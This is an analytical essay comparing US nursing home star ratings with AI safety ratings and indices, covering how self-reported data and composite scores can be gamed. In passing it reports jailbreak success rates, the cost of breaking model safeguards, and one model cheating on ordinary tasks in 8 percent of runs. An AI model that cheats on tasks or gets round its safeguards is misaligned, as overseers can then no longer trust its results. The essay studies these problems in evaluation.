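# AI safety ratings and the risk of gaming: what nursing home star ratings show

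## The nursing home star rating and the comparison with AI safety ratings

A composite rating combines several measures into one grade or score, so that people without the time or knowledge to weigh the measures themselves can still compare their options. Several organisations now rate the safety of AI models, or of the companies that develop them, in this way. The developers often supply part of the evidence and gain from a good grade, which raises the question of whether a single safety grade can stay informative.

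AI safety ratings have little history on which to test that question, but ratings of United States nursing homes have much more. In December 2008 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets standards for these homes and pays for much of their care, began publishing the Five-Star rating, which gives each home one to five stars and now appears on the agency's Care Compare website. According to GAO's *CMS Offers Useful Information on Website and Is Considering Additional Steps* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, more than 15,000 homes take part in the federal programmes and care for about 1.4 million residents. The number of homes has since fallen slightly, to 14,715 in Plante Moran's *CMS updates five-star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026), an analysis by an accounting firm.

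People choosing a nursing home cannot easily judge its quality. On a visit, they can look at the rooms and talk to the staff, but they cannot see how often residents develop pressure ulcers or return to hospital. When buyers know less about quality than sellers do, sellers can provide less of it, according to the literature review in *Nursing Homes*, a study of large care-home chains. A public rating narrows that gap, but buyers then have to trust the rating itself. *Web-Based Public Reporting as a Decision-Making Tool for Consumers of Long-Term Care*, a review of American and British report cards, concluded that users could not assess whether the information was trustworthy.

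The stars matter to the homes as well. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) cites research by Werner and colleagues in which one-star homes lost eight percent of their market share after the ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than six percent. Unusually, the homes' reports can also be checked against outside records. Hospitals, doctors and pharmacies bill Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and these bills (claims data) can show a fracture or a prescription that a home left out of its own reports.

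Applying lessons from nursing homes to AI is an argument by analogy, and other analogies are possible. An article in ProMarket proposes the film industry's voluntary age ratings as a model for AI. Nursing homes seem the closer case, because a parent can check a film's rating by watching the film, while the safety of a nursing home or an AI model is much harder to check. The analogy is weaker in other respects. CMS can exclude a home from Medicare and Medicaid payments, and state inspectors arrive unannounced, but private organisations that grade AI developers have no comparable power over them. Care in a nursing home also changes slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

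### The three domains and who supplies the data

The overall rating is based on three domains, each with its own star rating. CMS's technical guide, *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), describes them as follows.

| Domain | What it covers | Who supplies the data |
|---|---|---|
| Health inspections | Breaches of federal standards, from regular inspections, complaint investigations and infection-control visits | State inspectors |
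| Staffing | Six measures: three of nursing hours per resident, three of staff turnover | The home, from payroll records; the count of residents comes from the home's own assessments |
| Quality measures | Fifteen measures, such as falls with major injury, pressure ulcers and hospital admissions | The home's own assessments for ten measures, Medicare claims for five |

The assessments form the Minimum Data Set (MDS). A home's staff complete one for every resident at least once a quarter and send it to CMS. Homes report staffing separately, through the Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ), by submitting the hours that each employee worked each day. Both are self-report, meaning information that the rated party supplies about itself. Staffing hours are easier to check because they can be compared with payroll records, and a home that fails an audit of its hours or ignores the audit request drops to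 one staffing star. MDS entries are harder to check because they depend on the judgment and notes of the home's staff. When GAO reviewed the system in 2023, CMS ran automated checks on whether the MDS data were complete and had recently begun to audit the paperwork behind one measure, on antipsychotic drugs.

Under the point values in the 2023 guide, the ten self-reported MDS measures carry about 59 percent of the available points in the quality domain, and the five claims measures carry about 41 percent. The domain depends on self-report somewhat more than this, because CMS adjusts the claims measures for how sick a home's residents are. It divides the home's observed rate by the rate expected for such residents, then multiplies the result by the national rate. For hospital admissions and emergency visits, the expected rate is based partly on the residents' first MDS assessment.

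CMS's *Care Compare Five-Star Ratings of Nursing Homes* (2025) shows the size of these adjustments for one home, Eger Health Care and Rehabilitation Center on Staten Island, New York. Eger's long-stay residents made 0.49 emergency visits per 1,000 days, against an expected 1.70 and a national 1.669, which gives an adjusted rate of 0.48. For staffing, CMS divides a home's reported hours by the hours a typical home would give residents with the same needs, then multiplies the result by the national average of those expected hours. Eger reported 3.392 nursing hours per resident per day. The expected figure for its residents was 4.291 and the national average was 3.875, so its adjusted staffing was 3.063, lower than it reported.

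If a home recorded its residents as sicker than they are, one adjustment would make its hospital figures look better and the other would make its staffing look lower. The formulas do not show which effect would be larger, since different items in the assessment may feed into each one, but they do show that the home's own entries affect measures well beyond those labeled MDS.

### How inspection findings become stars

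Inspectors classify each breach by its severity and by how widely it occurs. CMS then assigns points, and a lower total is better.

| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for minimal harm only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential for more than minimal harm | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Actual harm | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Immediate jeopardy to health or safety | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Some of the more serious findings carry extra points when they also amount to substandard care, up to a maximum of 175 for the worst. Homes that fail to fix their problems get more points. The first return visit by inspectors adds none, but a second adds half of the inspection score, a third 70 percent and a fourth 85 percent.

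Recent findings count for more. Under the 2023 guide, CMS weighted the last three regular inspections at one half, one third and one sixth, from newest to oldest. CMS later dropped the oldest because a backlog had left some inspections in the calculation for more than 45 months (*Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare*, 2025). Since July 2025, the latest regular inspection and complaint and infection-control findings from the past twelve months have together carried 75 percent of the weight. The previous regular inspection and complaint and infection-control findings from one to three years ago carry the other 25 percent.

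The agency then grades on a curve within each state. The best 10 percent of homes get five stars and the worst 20 percent get one, with the rest split evenly among two, three and four. CMS chose this method because states inspect differently. Under the August 2026 cut points (the scores that separate one star level from the next) in CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), a home with 50 points would get one star in Kentucky and five in New Mexico. The cut points change every month, but CMS applies the new ones to a home only when that home's score changes. A score of 40 earned Eger two stars in late 2025, but by August 2026 a New York home newly scored at 40 would have received three.

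An inspection star therefore ranks a home against other homes in its state and is little guide to whether it meets any fixed standard of safety. The curve does keep the stars from bunching at the top, whatever the homes do, but it needs enough homes to compare. Guam has only one nursing home, so CMS uses the national cut points for it. Anyone who wanted to grade leading AI developers on a curve would also have too few to compare, and would have no national distribution to take cut points from.

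In the other two domains, a home's total points determine its stars. Staffing has a maximum of 380 points. Each quality measure is worth up to 100 or 150 points, and the total quality score can reach 2,300. Eger earned three stars for staffing with 235 points and five for quality with 1,785.

### The overall rating, step by step

CMS combines the three domain ratings without averaging them:

1. Start with the health inspection stars.
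2. Add one star if staffing has five stars; subtract one if staffing has one star.
3. Add one star if the quality measures have five stars; subtract one if they have one star.

The overall rating always stays between one and five stars. If a home has only one star for inspections, its staffing and quality ratings together can raise its overall rating by at most one star. Later changes to the inputs have not altered these steps. *Understanding CMS Quality Measures* (Storm, April 2026) gives the same three steps and the same limit.

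A hypothetical New York home has one isolated case of actual harm (20 points), two patterns of potential harm (8 each) and one isolated potential harm (4) at its latest inspection, for a total of 40 points. Its previous inspection found six isolated potential harms, for 24 points. The weighted score is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 24 = 36, which earns three stars under the August 2026 cut points. If the home also has five stars for staffing, its rating rises to four. Five stars for quality measures raise it to five, so Care Compare shows families the highest possible overall rating for a home whose inspection record is in the middle of the state. Eger gained one star instead of two, because it started with two inspection stars, got no change for staffing and gained one star for quality, which brought it to three overall.

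Some homes make the full jump from three inspection stars to five overall. Han and colleagues counted 125 such cases in data on 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013, and only four in which a home fell from five to three. In those years homes reported their staffing without the payroll system, so the stars that lifted them were based on weaker evidence than staffing stars are today. The count alone doesn't show whether the higher ratings came from good care or good paperwork.

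A home with one inspection star and the same top marks for staffing and quality would get three stars overall without the cap, but the cap limits it to two. CMS says the other domains should not greatly outweigh visits by trained inspectors, who may have found serious and recent problems. The cap does not apply to a home with two inspection stars, which can still reach four overall. Even a home recently cited for abuse that harmed a resident can reach four, although CMS marks it with a warning icon and limits its inspection rating to two stars.

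The steps also concentrate the rewards at certain cutoffs. A home that goes from two to four quality stars gains nothing in its overall rating, while one that goes from four to five can gain a star. When CMS raised the thresholds for quality stars in July 2026, Plante Moran counted 2,682 homes that lost exactly one quality star. Of these, 1,264 dropped from five to four or from two to one, which can lower the overall rating. A home close to either of those cutoffs has a strong reason to find a few more points, by better care or by other means.

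### Gaming, inflation and saturation

Gaming is raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Inflation is how much gaming or false reporting raises a rating above what true quality would earn. A rising score alone is not evidence of either. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* summarises earlier studies in which several measures improved after public reporting began, largely because nursing homes took steps to improve care.

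A rating is saturated when so many of the rated parties score near the top that it no longer separates them. This can happen without dishonesty. In its 2023 guide, CMS still scored most MDS measures against the distribution of results from 2017 and 2018, so every home could in principle improve past that old benchmark. According to Plante Moran, 57.3 percent of homes still had four or five quality stars after the thresholds rose in July 2026. By comparison, the inspection rating is graded on a curve that gives four or five stars to about a third of homes.

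Three kinds of conduct can make a score inaccurate, and they call for different remedies. The most obvious is false reporting. The antipsychotic measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs may be appropriate, so a home can keep residents out of its count by recording the diagnosis without grounds. Auditors can catch this by checking medical records.

Selective effort is harder to police because every entry may be accurate. Eger's report lists several measures that CMS tracks but leaves out of the stars, including weight loss, depressive symptoms and the use of anti-anxiety drugs. The rating also omits resident and family satisfaction, as *Associations between nursing home leadership turnover and resident satisfaction* notes. A home could move staff time from these matters to the ones that earn points. Its residents might really fall less often, and the improvement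 in the falls measure would then be accurate, but the overall stars would overstate how much the home had improved. Whether to call that gaming depends on what CMS says the rating measures. The agency's consumer page, *Five-Star Quality Rating System*, describes a five-star home as having much above average quality and doesn't mention selected tasks.

Nursing homes and CMS can both make honest mistakes. A nurse can misread a form, and in January 2026 CMS released a new version of the antipsychotic measure that wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia. CMS corrected the calculation in April and judged the effect on ratings small, according to *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*, a notice from the industry's trade association, AHCA/NCAL.

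The same measure shows how hard it is to separate these causes afterwards. The old version relied on MDS entries that covered only seven days, while the new one adds claims and other insurance records. When CMS announced the change, it expected the national share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics to rise from 14.64 to 16.98 percent. Some of that difference comes from drugs that homes should have reported but did not, some from residents who had been excluded from the count because of an unsupported diagnosis, and some from prescribing outside the seven days, which an honest home would also have missed.

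## How current AI safety ratings are built

Some organisations grade AI developers, mostly by reading what they publish about their policies, tests and plans, so a company can raise its grade by publishing better documents. Others score individual models by sending them prompts or tasks and counting the unsafe responses. These scores change only if the model responds differently to the test.

The most detailed company grades are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes twice a year. Artificial Analysis published the newest model scores on December 1 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). AILuminate is an older benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) from MLCommons, an association of companies and academics. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues described its method in *AILuminate* (2025). Gray Swan's *Frontier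 Hazard Tracker* and the research organisation FAR.AI's ranking, launched with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measure how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

| Rating | What it covers | Where the inputs come from | What the rater can verify | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies | Company documents, a company survey, outside benchmarks, news reports | Whether a document exists; not whether the company's claims are true | Average of reviewers' grades in each domain, then average of six domains |
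| Artificial Analysis | 56 models at launch | Five evaluations that the firm runs | Model responses | Mean of two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests |
| AILuminate (Ghosh and colleagues) | AI chat systems | Private prompts that MLCommons runs | Model responses, with human checks on a sample | Share of unsafe responses, compared with a reference system |
| Gray Swan | 78 model releases | 17 benchmarks that the company writes and runs | Model responses | No combined score; one result per benchmark |
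| FAR.AI (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) | Four models at launch | FAR.AI's own tests, under identical conditions | Whether the safeguards hold | Ranking by the cost of breaking the safeguards |

Developers also publish their own safety results, often in system cards (documents that report a developer's tests of a model), but each developer picks which tests to report. In *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues assembled a standard set of five safety benchmarks and noted that developers' reported results covered a narrow and idiosyncratic selection. They cited a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Two years later, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026), almost all leading developers reported results on capability benchmarks,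 while reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remained sparse. A developer that chooses its own tests can leave out the ones its model fails, which it can't do when raters run the same tests on every model.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Information Sharing has ten indicators, Current Harms has nine, and Risk Assessment has six. Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each. Risk Assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities, and Safety Frameworks covers the published rules the company says it will follow to manage them. Existential Safety covers its plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

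Many indicators record whether a company has published or signed something. In Information Sharing, reviewers consider whether a company discloses its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and whether it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also consider whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable. Reviewers can learn something about a company's position from an endorsement, but very little about the safety of its current models.

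Staff at the institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. They relied mainly on public documents from the companies, and also used benchmark results, news reports and assessments by other research organisations. They emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, and five of the nine answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. These five also rank highest in the index. Answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, and the answers can help a company in other parts of the index, for instance by giving reviewers details of a whistleblowing policy that the company has not made public.

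Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, so it would be wrong to conclude that the survey produced the ranking. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh in that edition. But reviewers also objected to gaps in its risk testing and to reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of minors.

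A panel of seven researchers and governance experts then read the evidence. Each reviewer graded the domains within their expertise from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), against absolute standards. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then the six domain scores to get the overall score.

The domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, so a reviewer who weighted the indicators within each domain equally would give each of the four Governance indicators about 4.2 percent of the overall score and each of the ten Information Sharing indicators about 1.7 percent. Reviewers are free to use other weights, so a company cannot work out how much a given change would raise its grade, whereas a nursing home can because CMS publishes the points for every measure. This discretion makes the index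 harder to target, but it also keeps readers from reproducing a grade. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the panel agreed or whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade.

The summer 2026 panel had one new member, and the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use. Either change could make a company's grade differ from the previous edition even if its conduct stayed the same.

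The largest weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". CMS also relies on self-reports, but it can send inspectors and the institute cannot. The institute left out some practices for which public evidence is scarce, such as how much companies spend on protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model). This avoids grading claims that nobody can check, but it leaves a serious security question out of the ratings.

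Low grades are also ambiguous, because when a company publishes little, reviewers cannot easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F in Governance and Accountability. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at these companies, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index lists changes each company could make to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". For four of the nine companies, the list includes publishing a full safety framework. A company that wrote a framework and followed it would probably become safer, but one that ignored its framework could get much of the same credit until somebody found out. Reviewers do catch some cases. They marked Meta down in Governance for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though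 it had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, and they criticised four companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. They needed evidence of what Meta did, but they could check the pledges by comparing successive versions of public documents.

### Why Meta outranks two companies with better grades on current harms

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for Current Harms, a full point above Meta's D-. Meta still finished ahead of both overall because it scored higher in other categories, as the institute's grade table shows.

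| Domain | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ (1.3) | F (0) | F (0) |
| Current Harms | D- (0.7) | C- (1.7) | C- (1.7) |
| Safety Frameworks | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) | D- (0.7) |
| Existential Safety | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and Accountability | D+ (1.3) | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Information Sharing | D+ (1.3) | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| Average of the letter grades | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
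| Published overall score | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Meta leads Z.ai by 1.3 points in both Risk Assessment and Governance, 1.0 in Safety Frameworks and 0.3 in Information Sharing, but trails by 1.0 in Current Harms. Its net lead is 2.9 points, an average of 0.48 across the six domains, which is close to the published gap of 0.44. Meta's Governance lead over Alibaba is only 0.6, and the same calculation gives an average lead of 0.37, compared with a published gap of 0.45.

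The Current Harms domain depends most on evidence from outside the companies. Four of its nine indicators are outside benchmarks, and reviewers called Alibaba's benchmark performance stronger than expected. The domain also covers company conduct, and reviewers held a $375 million jury finding on children's safety against Meta. The domains where Meta came out ahead depend more on what a company has written down. Z.ai and Alibaba have published no safety framework, so reviewers had little to grade.

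Some of Meta's score there reflects real work, since testing a model for dangerous abilities takes more than drafting a policy. Chinese companies may also have less reason to publish voluntary commitments, because the Chinese government regulates them through binding rules and official standards. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of those rules. Even so, the overall ranking would mislead a buyer who cared mainly about how a model behaves today.

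Current Harms now makes up about 17 percent of the total score. If the other five domains shared the rest equally, it would need to make up about 39 percent for Alibaba to tie with Meta, and about 44 percent for Z.ai to do so. Unlike CMS, which gives priority to inspections, the institute gives no priority to outside evidence in its average.

These sums are approximate because each letter covers a range of scores. Under the grade table, a company gets the highest grade whose point value its score reaches, so an F can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the average of the letters. Alibaba ranks ahead of Z.ai when the letters are averaged, but Z.ai leads by 0.01 in the published scores. The institute also graded OpenAI's 2.28 inconsistently, listing it as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

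Other company ratings overlap with this one. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, ranks companies' published safety frameworks. The institute took its four Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, and they cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. SaferAI also supplied its underlying evidence, though the institute's reviewers did their own scoring. If both organisations rank the same company highly, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

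Stanford researchers have also published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models. Anybody can check whether a company has disclosed something, so a transparency score avoids part of the verification problem. But a buyer cannot tell from the score whether the disclosure is true or the model is safe.

### One score for refusing and answering

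Artificial Analysis tests models itself, so it doesn't rely on results reported by developers. Its index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. The second rate matters because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The firm combines the two rates with a mean that gives more weight to refusals.

A single score of this kind can describe very different models. Suppose the mean were an ordinary average with two thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests. A model that refused 98 percent of harmful requests but answered only 80 percent of harmless ones would score 92. Another that refused 90 percent and answered 96 percent would also score 92, although it let through five times as many harmful requests. FORTRESS is a public evaluation whose name appears in one of the index's five components. Scale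 Labs publishes two FORTRESS scores for each model, one for its tendency to produce harmful content and one for its tendency to refuse harmless requests, so readers can see in which direction the model errs.

Four of the five components come from public evaluations, which developers can study and train on. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether refusals survive common attempts to get around them.

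Artificial Analysis deliberately left contested harms out of the first version of its index. This version covers subjects on which nearly everyone agrees that a model should refuse, such as child sexual abuse and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. These omissions make the scoring easier to defend, but they also make the index narrower than its name suggests, much as a nursing home's quality stars omit resident satisfaction. A buyer could mistake a high score for evidence about manipulation or privacy. The firm calls this version a starting point and plans to add more areas.

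Companies with an interest in the scores helped to decide which harms the index covers first. Artificial Analysis wrote the list of risks behind the index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations, and it says these partners identified the harms of most concern. NVIDIA, Microsoft and several of the others develop AI models. The harms covered are still among the most serious, so the companies did not steer the index toward trivial ones.

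Test conditions also affect the results. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include extra filters. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without separate safety filters, because a person with bad intentions could do the same. This is a fair test of what such a person could obtain, but a poorer guide for a hospital or bank that would install filters before using the model.

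### AILuminate's grade and its moving reference

MLCommons wrote more than 24,000 prompts per language for AILuminate. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the rest private for official tests. The prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, so it cannot detect problems that develop over a long conversation.

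A group of evaluator models labels each response safe or unsafe, and people check a sample. The score S is the percentage of unsafe responses. MLCommons then divides S by a reference system's score to get a ratio, S\*.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is 0.1 percent or less |
| Very Good | S\* is 0.5 or less |
| Good | S\* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S\* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
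| Poor | S\* is 3 or more |

MLCommons uses as its reference the score of the second-safest "accessible" system, meaning one with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At least two such systems will therefore always earn a Good or better.

If the reference gives unsafe responses to 2 percent of prompts, a model that also fails on 2 percent gets a Good, and one that fails on 1 percent gets a Very Good. If developers then release safer small models and the reference falls to 1 percent, the first model drops to Fair and the second to Good, although neither has changed. Ghosh and colleagues expected the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. This method could suit AI better than the state curves CMS uses for inspections, because it needs only two good comparison systems instead of a large population. Under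 this method, most grades show how a model compares with the field. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, which Ghosh and colleagues set beyond what any system then achieved.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists early English results for fifteen systems, whose models developers have long since replaced. Four systems were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large got a Fair through Mistral's ordinary service and a Good with an added filter on its output. The grade applies to the whole system, including any filters, so a buyer who sets up the same model differently may get a less safe system.

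The single overall grade is meant for people without technical training who face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a system. It hides a good deal of uncertainty. MLCommons tuned its evaluators to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. The evaluators make the same errors on the reference system, which partly cancels their effect on the grade, but Ghosh and colleagues warned that a result's margin of error can span more than one grade.

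MLCommons also planned for gaming. It keeps secret how it combines the evaluators' verdicts, so that developers cannot use the formula to obtain a perfect score. Its rules forbid tuning a system to refuse only the tested topics, and a developer that advertises a grade must sell the same system that MLCommons tested. Violations can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons enforces these rules through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers, so the protection against gaming depends partly on what developers report about themselves.

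### Separate results and prices

Gray Swan publishes each benchmark result separately, so readers have to decide how to weigh them. In its report on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, safeguards against help with chemical weapons failed in 5.7 percent of single attempts and those against help with biological weapons failed in 6.2 percent. The model also cheated in 8.0 percent of runs on ordinary tasks. Readers have to trust these tests without seeing them, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

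FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack from a model, and ranks models by that cost. In the July 2026 launch, testers broke the safeguards of two of the four models for less than $300 each and did not break those of the other two. A model's estimated cost doesn't depend on which other models are in the ranking, and it has no fixed maximum at which scores could bunch. When testers fail to break a model's safeguards, however, the amount they spent gives only a lower bound on the cost.

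### Double counting and scaling to the pool

Raters who do combine several measures can count the same fact twice without intending to. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models with harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals. For readers who wanted one number, Pal built a composite from four parts:

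- the attack success rate with jailbreak prompts
- the share of confused replies, neither a clear refusal nor clear help
- the rise in the success rate from plain to jailbreak prompts
- the difference in success rates between cybercrime and weapons-related requests

Across the twelve models, the first and third parts have a correlation of 0.996, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The rise equals the jailbreak rate minus the plain rate, and the plain rate was low for most models, so the rise was almost equal to the jailbreak rate. As a result, two of the composite's four equal parts measure one thing. Pal pointed this out and offered the score only as a description.

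Counting the rise can have a modest effect on a single model's score. Mixtral-8x7B, a model from Mistral, gets about 49 points out of 100 for its jailbreak rate and 47 for the rise. Its composite score is about 58, and recalculating it from Pal's figures without the rise gives roughly 62.

Similar overlaps are possible in the company grades. A company that publishes a safety framework earns credit in the Safety Frameworks domain and can earn it again in Information Sharing, where one indicator tracks pledges made at the 2024 Seoul summit to develop such frameworks. With the letter grades converted to points, Risk Assessment and Information Sharing correlate at about 0.94 across the nine companies, compared with 0.79 for Current Harms and Information Sharing. Nine companies is a small sample, and a careful company may do well in both domains. But reviewers who use the same company documents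 for several domains have less independent evidence than six separate grades suggest.

Pal's composite also scores models only relative to each other. On each part, the best model in the pool gets 100 points, the worst gets 0, and the rest fall in between. Gemini-2.5-Pro was best on every part, so it scores 100 overall, even though jailbreak prompts succeeded against it 9.4 percent of the time. A model's score can also change when other models are removed from the pool. Mixtral scores 58 overall, with a jailbreak rate of 41.0 percent, well below the pool's worst rate of 70.8 percent. Without the six small models, Mixtral would have the worst rate and get 0 for that part. Its overall score would then fall to 0, because Pal multiplies the parts together before taking a root.

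Raters can keep a model's score from depending on its rivals by fixing the scale in advance. *Seclens* (2026), a method for scoring how well models find security flaws in software, sets caps for measures such as cost. With a cap of $0.50 per task, a model that costs $0.10 gets 0.8 out of 1, whatever its rivals cost. Raters still have to choose the cap, and as models improve, many can reach the top of a fixed scale, which then no longer separates them.

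A rating also needs a rule for missing evidence. *Seclens* leaves an unavailable measure out of the average and spreads its weight over the others. This is harmless when a test cannot apply to a model, but in a rating built on self-report it would reward a developer for withholding a bad result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a comparison of ten models, fills gaps with estimates, which make up 13 of its 70 basic entries. It also mixes measures of behaviour with measures of disclosure, so it does not emphasise the resulting ranking. For Mistral Large 3, the behaviour measures average 0.655 and the governance measures 0.330. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers tend to give low grades where evidence is missing, which removes the reward for withholding results but can penalise a safe company that publishes little.

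### Averages and minimum thresholds

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Anthropic has the institute's highest overall grade, a C+, with a B+ for Information Sharing but a D+ for Existential Safety. A reader who sees only the C+ would not know that reviewers found Anthropic's plans for controlling advanced AI "entirely inadequate".

A rater could instead cap each company's overall grade at its worst domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. No company could make up for missing safety plans with good disclosure, but the grade would no longer distinguish Meta from Mistral, whose average scores were 1.32 and 0.33. Companies with an F in Existential Safety also couldn't raise their overall grade by improving in other domains.

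There are compromises between the two, such as CMS's cap on homes with one inspection star. Pal multiplies the parts, so a very low part reduces the score more than it would in an ordinary average, and a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside its ranking, so a model can rank above its rivals and still fall short of the standard. FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defences that other developers already use. This makes it hard for a developer to call the standard impractical, but it ties the minimum to what the industry already does, which may be less than safety requires.

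## What theory predicts when the rated party can influence the score

MLCommons keeps part of its scoring formula secret to prevent gaming, a problem economists have worried about for decades. In a 1975 piece on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

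That version of the law is too sweeping to guide a rater. A measure under pressure can lose a little information or nearly all of it, and the law gives no way to work out how much. Later models make it possible to work this out, at least under stated assumptions.

### Effort moves toward what the rating rewards

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for test results makes drilling more valuable to the teacher but doesn't change the value of discussion, so the teacher shifts time from discussion to drilling.

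The best size for the bonus depends on how the two duties affect each other. If they compete for the same hours, the bonus should be based on the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. That difference can be zero or negative even when the measured work is useful and measured perfectly. If doing one duty makes the other easier, the bonus should be larger.

In the extreme case, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that the builder will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and divide them as the homeowner asks, and that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for speed then leads the builder to spend all those hours on speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee.

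Nursing homes probably fall between these cases. If a home has a fixed number of nursing hours, the theory predicts that unrated outcomes such as weight loss will get worse. But a home might respond to the rating by hiring another nurse, who would prevent falls and notice that a resident had stopped eating.

A rater cannot offer a flat fee because it does not control how families or buyers respond to its grades. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies are more practical. An employer can limit what workers do instead of rewarding them. Federal nursing home standards work partly this way, since inspectors can cite a home for neglecting care that earns no quality points. An employer can also assign measurable and unmeasurable duties to different people. This division would help less in a nursing home, where both groups draw on the same budget.

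The drilled students in this model do learn basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Her students' scores rose without any learning, so a different model fits that case better.

### How much weight a manipulable report deserves

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, modelled a report that mixes quality with skill at gaming. Each party has a quality q and a gaming ability g, and the rater can see neither. The rater multiplies the party's report by a weight b and adds a constant to get the rating, so one extra unit in the report raises the rating by b. Inflating a report costs more the further the party goes, in proportion to the square of the distance, and a higher g makes it cheaper. The party stops where the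 next unit would cost as much as it gains, which happens at g·b. Its report is therefore:

a = q + g·b

The weight a rater gives a report determines how much the rated party games it. If the rater gives reports no weight, they are all honest, but the rater is ignoring them.

Suppose that q and g are uncorrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that the constant removes the average amount of gaming. Measured from the averages, the rating is b·q + b²·g, so it misses true quality by b²·g − (1 − b)·q. The average of the squared miss, known as the mean squared error, is:

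(1 − b)² + b⁴

| Weight b | How a rater might arrive at it | Error from underusing true differences, (1 − b)² | Error from gaming, b⁴ | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignore the report | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Refit until the weight settles | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | Assume that reports will stay honest | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

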